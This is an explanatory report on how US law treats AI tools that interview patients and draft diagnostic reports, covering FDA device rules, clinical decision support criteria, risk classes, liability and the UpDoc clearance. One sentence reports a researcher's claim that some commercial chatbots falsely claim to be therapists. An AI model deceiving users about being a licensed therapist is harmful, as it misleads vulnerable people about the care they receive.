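# AI tools that interview patients and write diagnostic reports: medical device classification, clinical evidence and liability

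## What these tools do and which laws govern them

An interview tool is software that questions a patient in conversation to collect symptoms and medical history. Many of these tools also infer what may be wrong and write a generated report describing it for the patient or a clinician. Older symptom checkers asked fixed questions with boxes to tick. Current tools run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Patients can describe their symptoms in their own words, and the software writes its questions and report in response.

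Google has tested one of these tools, its medical AI AMIE, in a working primary care clinic. The Lancet published the evaluation, according to the company's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients in Boston talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Each patient got a list of possible diagnoses, and some lists included next steps to raise at the visit. Doctors followed the chats live and received the transcripts, and the study set safety criteria in advance for stopping a conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

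Three bodies of law apply to these tools. Device law governs whether a company may sell them, professional licensing law governs who may diagnose, and civil liability law governs who compensates a patient harmed by a wrong report. Different officials apply each body of law, and a mistake that matters a great deal under one can hardly matter under another.

### One encounter, step by step

The running example from here on is an invented tool that interviews adults with new abdominal pain by text. It comes in three versions.

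| Version | What the software writes | Who reads it first | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A report with a likely diagnosis and an urgency | The patient | The patient |
| B | The same report, as a draft | A physician, who sees the patient and signs it | The physician |
| C | A summary of the interview, with no diagnosis | A physician | The physician |

Suppose a 29-year-old man opens the tool one evening. His pain began around the navel that morning and has moved to the lower right of his belly, and he has vomited twice. Most medical students would think of appendicitis.

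The tool starts by asking where the pain is, when it began and what makes it worse. Errors at this point come mostly from facts that never reach the software. The tool may not ask whether the pain has moved, the man may write "stomach" for anything between his ribs and his groin, and nobody presses on his belly. Wording matters too, more than it would with a nurse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told its outside advisers in a briefing paper that a slightly different phrasing of the same request can produce a different response (*Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2024).

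The model then turns the answers into a list of possible conditions, which clinicians call a differential diagnosis. It can rank them badly even when it has every fact right. The FDA noted that a chatbot working from free text may receive a combination of symptoms, history and test results that never came up during its development.

The software then writes the report, which may not match the interview. For example, the report might contain the sentence "The pain has stayed around the navel" when the man typed the opposite. This is usually called hallucination, meaning false content that reads just like the true content around it. The FDA gave the example of a program that summarises a visit and adds a diagnosis nobody had raised. The report can also overstate or understate the urgency. If it advises this man to wait three days, he could lose his appendix and suffer much worse harm. A tool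 that sends everyone with cramps to the emergency department also does harm, though it is less dramatic.

In Version A, the man reads that he probably has a stomach bug and goes to bed. In Version B, a physician examines him and can find the tender spot, but has already read a fluent draft diagnosis. The draft creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Version C can still include the false sentence about the navel, even though it offers no diagnosis. That error may be harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, which a physician will question, because a line in a history looks like something the patient reported. Researchers have run experiments on how often physicians catch such errors.

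### One error under three bodies of law

Stay with the false sentence, and suppose that the man used Version A, stayed at home and had a burst appendix two days later.

A device regulator assesses the product across all the patients it is meant for, so one false sentence does not settle much. The regulator asks how often the tool writes false sentences, how serious they tend to be, what the maker did to prevent them, and whether the benefit outweighs the remaining risk. In the United States, the regulator is the FDA. In the European Union, the maker of any device above the lowest class usually goes to a notified body, an independent organisation with authority to assess devices. Either would treat the burst appendix mainly as evidence about the product, and the maker may be required to report it.

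A licensing authority, such as a US state medical board, first asks who made the diagnosis. In Version B, it was the physician who signed the report. In Version A, no person made it, and that would be true even if the report had correctly named appendicitis. The false sentence therefore hardly matters to this question. It matters somewhat more in Version B, where a board might ask whether a physician who signs drafts unread is practising competently.

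A court hearing the man's claim for compensation considers only his case. His lawyers could argue negligence, meaning that someone failed to meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. They could also argue product liability, the duty of a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Either way, they must show that the error caused his injury. If he never opened the report, or if his appendix had already burst when he did, he would probably recover nothing for the false sentence.

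A company can owe this man money even if it has every permission to sell its tool, and selling a tool without authorisation can be illegal whether or not it has hurt anyone.

### Intended purpose, risk class and accuracy

Whether device law applies depends mostly on the product's intended purpose, or "intended use" in US law, which is what the maker says or shows the product is for. The US statute covers articles that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other things. The test is "objective" intent, which the FDA can infer from labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Printing "not for diagnosis" under a heading that reads "likely diagnosis" is therefore unlikely to help the maker much.

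As a result, the same code can fall under different legal rules. The FDA's 2024 briefing paper sorted generative products into non-devices, devices that pose so little risk that the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements, and devices on which it focuses its oversight. Software that gives patients their own diagnosis, as Version A does, belongs in the last group. Software that gives professionals specific outputs for diagnosis can belong there too, but US law exempts some clinical decision support (software that informs a clinician's decision about a patient), so Versions B and C need a closer look.

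Once a product is classified as a medical device, its risk class determines how much review it gets. The classes run from I to III in the United States and through I, IIa, IIb and III in the European Union, where Rule 11 covers software. In the United States, most Class I devices are exempt from review before sale, while Class III devices need full premarket approval.

In August 2026 the FDA suggested a more detailed way to assess risk in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two axes: how independently the software acts or directs action, and how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. For abdominal pain, the potential harm is nearly the same across versions, since a missed appendicitis is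 equally bad whoever reads the report, so A and C differ almost entirely in independence. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the grid translates into Classes I to III. The grid also does not help determine which functions are devices in the first place.

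Evidence for these tools often reports sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the tool clears. In an invented example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity assesses 1,000 adults with new abdominal pain, 50 of whom have appendicitis. It flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also flags 190 of the 950 people without appendicitis and clears the other 760. Of the 235 people flagged, only 45 (about 19%) have appendicitis.

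A maker can usually set the tool to raise the alarm more readily, which reduces misses but adds false alarms, or less readily, which does the opposite. The acceptable balance depends on the version. In Version B, a physician checks the 190 false alarms before anyone has surgery and may catch some of the 5 misses. In Version A, those 5 people receive a reassuring text and stay at home.

### What generative models change for a regulator

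Both numbers are calculated as if the tool always gives the same patient the same answer. If the man with the moving pain goes through the interview twice, and one report names appendicitis while the other names a stomach bug, it is unclear whether to count his appendicitis as detected. Testers can repeat every case many times and publish how much the results vary, but that takes more work than testing a program that always returns the same output.

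The FDA's 2024 briefing paper lists variable output and open-ended input as two of the difficulties. A text field allows an unlimited number of answers, unlike a form with twenty checkboxes, and the FDA called it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input. Testers therefore have to use a sample, and someone has to argue that it represents the patients who will use the tool.

Fabricated statements can also change what kind of product a tool is. The FDA gave the hypothetical example of an app that looks up whether a herb and a drug interact and summarises the published findings. The agency generally does not regulate an ordinary version because the risk is so low. Without adequate controls, a generative version with the same stated purpose might produce an instruction to take some other combination, which would be directing treatment. Version C of the abdominal pain tool has the same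 weakness. Its maker promises a summary with no diagnosis, but if the model occasionally adds "consistent with gastroenteritis", the product is at times much closer to Version B. In 2026 the FDA also raised the case of chat tools that become more directive over many turns, starting with general information and ending with an instruction.

Most makers adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model often supplied by another company, instead of building their own. They may know little about its training data or when it will change. Under existing FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, the device maker "generally gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility". When the agency wrote the briefing paper, it had not yet authorised any AI device whose model keeps learning in use.

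This also makes it harder to use the most common US route to market, 510(k) clearance, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA thought a generative device would likely differ technologically from an older device with the same purpose, in ways that raise new safety questions.

The agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about these problems at the committee's first meeting, on November 20 and 21, 2024. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee advised keeping sensitivity and specificity for diagnostic devices and adding repeatability, hallucination rates, the severity of errors, and performance in different populations and settings. Members worried that human-like text could lead people to rely on a device too much, and they considered an adequately trained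 human in the loop essential to safety. Version A fits poorly with this advice because the patient is the only human in the loop.

According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team develops ways to score AI-written medical reports, said that standard measures of text similarity fail to capture medical context. For example, "the pain has moved" and "the pain has not moved" have opposite meanings but share almost every word. Bernardo Bizzo, who presented a quality programme of the American College of Radiology, suggested tracking what clinicians change between the draft and the final report, especially the changes that matter clinically. Version B would produce such data every day, but Version A would not, because it produces no second text to compare. A low rate of changes could mean that the drafts are good or that physicians are inattentive, and the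 rate alone is not enough to tell which.

At the meeting, the advocacy group Public Citizen urged the FDA to adopt stricter oversight than current rules require.

The agency's 2026 discussion paper instead considers assessing devices in a way modelled on how people qualify as doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported this "competency-based approach", in which a maker would put a device through benchmark tests and then confirm the results clinically. The approach answers the sampling problem fairly well, because medical students are not examined on every possible patient either. It also brings device law close to licensing law, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The discussion paper does not address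 whether the agency would need new powers, and it is not guidance and changes no policy. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative AI-enabled.

The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, the society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. One point of dispute is who should be responsible for the tools. The 2024 committee wanted manufacturers, health systems and clinicians to share responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to place responsibility for safety and performance on the technology companies, which they consider best equipped to evaluate the tools. The FDA can do part of that by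 requiring more testing and monitoring from makers. But it does not decide malpractice claims, so a physician who signed the draft about the navel would still have to answer for it in court.

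## Deciding whether the tool is a medical device in the United States

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". The definition also covers articles intended to treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. On its own, it would include a lot of fairly harmless software, such as a program that warns a pharmacist when two drugs interact. In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to exclude several kinds of software function. The exemption for clinical decision support is in section 520(o)(1)(E).

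The exemption applies to functions, so one product can have an exempt part and a regulated part. To be exempt, a function must meet all four of the statute's criteria. Even then, it remains a device if it meets the statutory criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also regulate an exempt function as a device by issuing an order, after public comment, finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

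The FDA interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. The guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, so a maker can defend a different reading of the statute at its own risk. The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They report that then-commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

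### The four criteria for clinical decision support

Criterion 1 rules out software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or sensor, or a pattern, by which the FDA means repeated measurements of a signal. A typed interview about belly pain involves none of these, but small additions would change that. A phone photo of the man's abdomen would count as a medical image, and so would an old holiday photo if the software examined it for a medical purpose. A single temperature reading is acceptable, but a continuous feed from a wearable sensor is a pattern. Spoken interviews also need care, because the FDA lists software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of coughs or recited sentences as a device. Software that transcribes speech and reasons only from the text probably meets the criterion, though the FDA gives no example of it.

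Criterion 2 requires the software to work with medical information. For a particular patient, this means information of the kind that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients when making a decision, and the FDA includes symptoms among its examples. The criterion also covers general medical information, such as studies and practice guidelines, which the agency expects someone to have independently verified as accurate and reliable. That verification is difficult for language models. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the briefing paper for its outside advisers, the training datasets are often so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. A maker can have the model look up and cite current guidelines, but the model has still learned from the rest of its training data. The 2026 guidance does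 not settle how much that matters.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations "to a health care professional". Output addressed to patients fails this criterion, and the FDA concludes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The limit also has a practical reason. The exemption depends on a trained person who can test the software's suggestion against other evidence, and the man with the moving pain has no such training and little other evidence. "Professional" includes nurses, pharmacists and anyone else whom a state licenses, registers or certifies to give care. The criterion applies to the user the maker intends, so Version A does not become exempt when a physician tries it on his own stomach ache.

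Some recommendations to professionals also fail Criterion 3. The software may inform a decision but may not replace or direct the professional's judgment, and it fails if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". It may give a list of possible diagnoses, even a ranked one.

Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the maker state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what information the software has about the patient and what is missing. The FDA recommends this explanation even for complex or proprietary software.

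The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is still a device, because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives no details of how the cases were spread across sites and kinds of patient, and does not identify the variables that most influenced the recommendation. Identifying those variables is particularly hard for a language model. If a physician asks why it suggested gastroenteritis, it will write sensible reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the answer. A more promising approach is to print the patient's own words and the relevant guideline passage beside each proposed diagnosis, so that the physician can check it without understanding the model.

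### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer professionals a list of options to qualify for the exemption. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) recounts critics' argument that this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single answer. The FDA now says it intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements, if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

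Software that benefits from enforcement discretion is still legally a device. The FDA has kept its rule that software with a specific diagnostic output fails Criterion 3, and has promised only not to enforce it in some cases. A later commissioner could withdraw that promise without a change in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger call the new treatment "a bit confusing" because the agency dropped its statement that software with a single output is a device but kept the underlying rule.

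The FDA also does not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. The best clue to its meaning is one of the agency's examples, in which software gives a professional a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The professional must review, revise and finalise the output, and the software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". That condition is hard to meet for abdominal pain, which has dozens of causes.

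In another example, software takes the findings that a radiologist has already made from an image and drafts a summary for the patient's report, "including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines". The radiologist or another professional then reviews, revises and finalises it. The FDA does not intend to oversee this software unless it analyses the image itself or bases its diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. The second exception could be a serious obstacle for a general-purpose model.

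The FDA already regulates products that read medical images. According to MedTech Dive, it has given breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review, to features from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports.

In 2022 the FDA put its concerns about automation bias and time-sensitive decisions under Criterion 3, as Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) describes. The current guidance puts them mainly under Criterion 4. The FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The January 29 correction removed leftover references to time-critical decisions, but several of the FDA's examples still cite both criteria.

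The move makes little difference for emergency software, which remains a device. It cannot benefit from the new enforcement discretion, which covers only software that meets the other criteria. For example, the FDA intends to exercise this discretion for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from a few routine facts, but not for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The same applies to software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain from trauma or other emergencies. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is also a device.

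### The general wellness policy

Section 520(o)(1)(B) separately exempts software from device law if it is intended to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, goes a little further. The agency does not intend to examine whether a low-risk product that is only for general wellness is a device.

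Acceptable claims include managing stress, sleeping better and keeping a healthy weight. Makers can also mention some chronic diseases, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle may reduce the risk of those diseases or help someone live well with them. For example, an app may promote exercise that "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". It may not offer to treat an anxiety disorder or diagnose obesity.

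The FDA looks at the labelling, advertising, user interface and functions together. A product falls outside the policy if any of them includes a reference to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold, a prompt for specific clinical action, guidance on treatment, or a claim of clinical accuracy. The ban on naming diseases is hard to reconcile with the permission to mention high blood pressure. The policy probably means that a maker can name a disease when discussing lifestyle in general, but not when interpreting a user's own results.

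When a reading is outside the range suited to wellness use, the policy also allows the product to tell the user that seeing a health care professional could be helpful. The product must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

None of this helps the abdominal pain tool much, because an interview about pain that started this morning is about a symptom. Removing the word "appendicitis" from the report would not turn it into lifestyle advice. A food diary that links late meals to discomfort might qualify if its maker presents it as a way to build better eating habits. The policy is more useful for products that start from everyday data. In 2024, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that, according to the company, the feature did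 not need an FDA submission before launch.

### Disclaimers and general-purpose chatbots

The FDA comes closest to ruling on disclaimers in its wellness policy. One example is a wearable for elite athletes that estimates electrolyte balance, lactate and haemoglobin. Its maker advertises it to athletes, labels it for fitness use only and disclaims any use in diagnosis. The FDA accepts it as a wellness product if the maker has validated the readings. In another example, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure would lose its status as a wellness product if claims about any of its functions implied medical use.

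Because the test of intent is objective, a disclaimer helps very little unless it agrees with everything else about the product.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because millions of people describe their symptoms to products that are also offered for writing emails and code, usually under a notice such as "not medical advice". In practice, they are outside device law for now, and MedTech Dive describes them as outside the FDA's purview. The FDA took a similar view of the underlying models in a 2024 briefing paper, noting that developers generally do not intend them as devices. But it added that a chatbot used to diagnose or treat mental health conditions may meet the definition of a device.

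Chatbots sold for every sort of task probably fall outside the device definition because they have no particular medical purpose, not because they carry a disclaimer. Deleting the notice would not give them one. Version A would still interview people about their pain and tell them what is probably wrong, even if its maker added the same notice.

The uncertain cases are in between. Suppose the chatbot's maker adds a health section, invites users to connect their medical records, trains the model to take a structured history, and runs an advertisement about a customer whose cancer it spotted. Each step is evidence of a medical purpose, and after all of them a "not medical advice" disclaimer would be hard to take seriously. It is less clear whether knowing how people use the chatbot would be enough to establish a medical purpose. The company can surely tell from its own data that many users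 want a diagnosis, and it may have improved the model's medical answers for that reason. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does not resolve this. According to Covington, the agency acknowledged that many generative functions in health care may fall outside its oversight but did not explain which ones.

People who want the FDA to regulate these chatbots mostly base their case on harm. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. He also said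 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

It is also arguably unfair that a small company that openly sells Version A must deal with device law, while a much larger company can give the same man the same wrong answer through a general chatbot without device review. This rewards companies for being vague about what their products are for. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

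The case against regulation relies partly on the statute, under which a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, responded to the discussion paper in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It argued that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition, and warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful products. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because its members include foundation model providers, but that does not weaken its argument from the statute. Search engines and medical encyclopaedias also help people guess what is wrong with them, and the FDA does not review either as a device.

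Regulation could also backfire, because the easiest way for a company to avoid being a device maker would be to have its chatbot refuse health questions. That would protect people the chatbot would have falsely reassured, but people it would have correctly told to go to hospital would lose that advice. Whether refusal does more good than harm depends on how accurate the chatbots are and what people would do without them.

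Under current law, the statutory argument is probably stronger for a chatbot that really is sold for general use. The argument from harm is a good reason for Congress to consider changing the definition. It is also a reason for the FDA to use the objective test, as it already can, against companies that promote a general chatbot for diagnosis and rely on a disclaimer.

### Versions A, B and C under the criteria

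The table applies the four criteria to the invented tool for adults with new abdominal pain. All three versions use typed text only.

| Criterion | Version A (report to patient) | Version B (draft to physician) | Version C (summary to physician) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Probably met | Probably met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Failed | Doubtful with one diagnosis, better with a list | Probably met |
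| 4. Basis that a professional can review | Failed | Probably failed, because the decision is urgent | Probably met |
| Likely result | Device | Device | Not a device, with some doubt |

Version A is the most clearly a medical device. Its maker intends it for diagnosis, which brings it within section 201(h), and it addresses the patient, which rules out the exemption. The maker might still avoid the device requirements through enforcement discretion. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), the FDA does not enforce those requirements against some lower-risk device software. The agency has traditionally treated simple symptom checkers this way. These match a checklist of common symptoms to possible conditions and say when to see a doctor. It would be unwise for Version A's maker to rely on the argument that its tool is just a better symptom checker,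 because the tool reasons from free text, names a likely diagnosis and tells the patient how urgent it is.

Version B involves a physician at the right point but may still fail in two ways. Its draft names one likely diagnosis, but a stomach bug and appendicitis are both plausible in a 29-year-old with a day of pain and vomiting. A single diagnosis is seldom the only clinically appropriate option in such cases, so the new enforcement discretion would rarely apply. The maker can fix this by having the software produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

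Urgency is a harder problem, and it probably makes Version B a device. The FDA considers a 24-hour cardiovascular prediction too urgent for discretion, and a report that labels new abdominal pain by urgency looks similar. The maker could argue that appendicitis develops over hours, so a physician with the patient in the room has time to read the transcript and do an examination. The FDA also does not treat every serious illness as time-critical. Its examples of non-devices include software that lists diagnostic and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms, provided that the professional can review the basis for the list. A version for people whose pain has lasted for months, with a ranked list and no urgency label, would have a much better chance of qualifying for the exemption. The maker would have to design the tool to turn away people with sudden pain, because stating that restriction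 in the product labeling would not be enough.

Version C gives the physician a summary without a diagnosis. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet Criterion 3, which favors the maker. But the agency's examples mostly concern information already in the medical record, such as software that helps to assemble discharge papers, whereas Version C creates new information by choosing what to ask. If the model internally favors a stomach bug and stops asking about the location of the pain, its summary will steer the physician toward that diagnosis without naming it. Supplying the full transcript would help, because the physician could see which questions were left out. Any stray diagnosis in a summary would also count against the maker.

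The FDA has not directly said whether software can meet criterion 3 when the patient uses it but only the physician receives the report, as in versions B and C. Criterion 3 concerns who receives the recommendation, and on that reading a patient who answers questions is just a source of information. One of the FDA's examples, in which the patient also supplies the data, supports this reading. Software that tracks how many steps a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day and gives the clinician a list of follow-up options can be exempt.

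Unlike a step counter, the tool talks to the patient, and its questions can convey advice. If it asks the man whether the pain has moved to the lower right and whether he can get to an emergency department tonight, he will infer that he may need urgent care. He may infer otherwise if it thanks him and says that the doctor will read his answers on Thursday. The FDA's guidance contains no example of software that questions patients in conversation and reports only to a professional, so a maker has to reason from examples that fit imperfectly.

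A responsible maker would want the tool to stop the interview and tell the man to go to hospital if his answers suggested appendicitis. But that message is a recommendation to a patient based on his own symptoms, so it fails Criterion 3 even if the rest of the tool meets every criterion. A fixed notice telling all users to call emergency services if they have severe pain is less likely to count as a recommendation about a particular patient, but it is also less likely to persuade this man to go.

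If the tool includes the personal warning, the FDA would follow its *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) and review the device function, considering the other functions only so far as they affect it. The interview would affect the warning considerably, because the warning depends entirely on what the interview asks. The maker could leave the warning out to avoid device law, but then a patient with a dangerous condition might wait days for someone to read his answers. The maker could instead include the warning and seek authorisation for it, in which case the next step is to work out the risk class.

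## Risk class and route to market in the United States

Versions A and B of the abdominal pain tool are probably medical devices, and so is Version C if it gives patients personal warnings. The maker now has to find out each version's risk class and how to get permission to sell it. Both depend partly on how dangerous the device is and partly on whether a similar device is already on sale.

### Three classes and three routes

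Every device must meet the general controls set by US law. In a clearance letter for a diabetes app, FDA (2025) listed the main ones, including annual registration, good manufacturing practice and truthful labelling. A device is in Class I if general controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Class II devices may also need special controls, which the FDA writes for a specific type of device. These can require a particular performance test or warning. A device is in Class III if neither kind of control is enough and it supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, or poses a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

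| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | An equivalent device, called the predicate, is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the predicate |
| De Novo classification | No predicate exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General controls, usually with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
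| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, gives that assurance for this particular device |

To decide on a 510(k), the FDA first compares the new device's intended use with the predicate's. If they differ, the new device cannot take this route. If they are the same, the FDA compares the technology. A difference in technology is acceptable if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker's data show that the new device performs as well as the predicate.

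A new type of device with no predicate automatically starts in Class III, even if it is fairly low-risk. Its maker can file a De Novo request for the FDA to move it down to Class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new classification for that type of device, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others. The first maker therefore pays for the studies and negotiates the controls, and its competitors can follow with a 510(k). "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, the Honigman lawyer, told MedTech Dive. Companies that stay outside device law for now avoid the expense of going first.

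The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI-enabled devices have come through the 510(k) route, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The association complains that the route limits how many uses a maker can seek clearance for at one time, which is awkward for software that can take on new uses.

### What the FDA cleared for UpDoc

The diabetes app UpDoc is the closest thing to a cleared interview tool. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency received the company's submission on September 29, 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on December 23. The company announced the clearance in June 2026.

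UpDoc is a prescription app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how it works. A clinician uses a web portal to enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or speaking. Software in the cloud uses the clinician's rule and these data to calculate the next dose.

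The dosing rule is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same dose. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm handles the dosing. By default, the app can change a dose by at most 20% at a time, which is 4 units for a patient taking 20. The clinician can set a different limit.

In the summary that the FDA published with its letter, the company states that UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms". Patients only record whether they have a symptom. If the clinician's plan covers it, the app follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or telling the patient to seek medical attention. If not, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. An UpDoc user who reported new belly pain would therefore probably be told to see someone, without getting an opinion on the cause. That is safe, but the abdominal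 pain tool has to give such an opinion.

UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients enter their data into d-Nav on a keypad. The FDA accepted voice and chat as another way to supply much the same information to the same sort of calculator, and put UpDoc in Class II as a drug dose calculator. The regulation for this category is titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". It covers calculators that work from empirical equations and contains no detailed list of special controls, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, so it has some interest in presenting the route as open.

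The clearance also covers a plan for future changes. The company may add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data without a new 510(k), as long as the dosing logic remains deterministic. The published list of changes does not include replacing the language model.

### The evidence behind the clearance

UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing for the submission, and the entry under clinical studies in the FDA decision summary is "Not applicable". The maker supplied software and cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely. A 510(k) can include a clinical study. For example, the FDA used this route for SmartAdjust, software that automates insulin dosing, after a study in which participants' blood sugar control improved.

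This is easier to defend for a fixed calculation than for a conversation. Engineers can check that a dosing rule gives the right answer for a very large number of readings. The weak point is the input. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records 150, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. Innolitics also sees such recording errors as the main risk from the language model. The published documents don't give a rate for them, although the usability studies may have caught some.

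UpDoc's history includes a randomised trial that Stanford researchers ran from March 2021 to December 2022 and published in *JAMA Network Open* a year later. They tested a voice-based conversational AI that helped patients manage basal (long-acting) insulin. The trial is relevant to whether patients can adjust insulin by talking to software, but it is weak evidence about the language models in UpDoc's product. UpDoc was using GPT-4 among other models by January 2024, according to press reports that Innolitics cites, and the trial cannot have tested GPT-4 because OpenAI released it three months after the trial ended. The FDA's decision summary does not rely on the trial.

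### Whether UpDoc was the first

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models. In September 2026, three months after the company's announcement, the health department's spokesperson said that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI-enabled device. These statements conflict if every device containing a language model counts as generative.

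They may be using different definitions. The function that the FDA cleared calculates doses and uses no generative AI. The published clearance documents refer to a "Conversation Service" but never mention a language model. The software the FDA reviewed may also have differed from what the company now sells. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics wondered whether the company meant a newer clearance not yet in the public database, but by August it was treating the December clearance as the relevant one.

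The difference in definitions seems the most likely explanation, since the company had spoken publicly about its language models long before it applied. If so, UpDoc may well be the first cleared device in which a language model talks to patients, but the FDA has still not authorised one in which a generative model produces the medical advice. A company that wants to sell Version A needs a precedent for generated advice, and UpDoc does not provide one.

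### Why a diagnostic tool needs a different route

The first obstacle is intended use. UpDoc calculates a dose within an existing treatment plan for patients who have already been diagnosed, so it cannot be the predicate for Version A, which starts with a person whose illness nobody has identified. The FDA has cleared many programs that look for disease on scans, but analysing an image, usually for a radiologist, is a different intended use from interviewing a patient at home.

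Even with a suitable predicate, Version A's technology would be an obstacle to clearance. The model chooses each question according to the diagnoses it currently rates as likely, so the conversation is part of the diagnosis and raises safety questions that a keypad and a formula do not. In UpDoc, the conversation collects inputs for a calculation that engineers can test separately.

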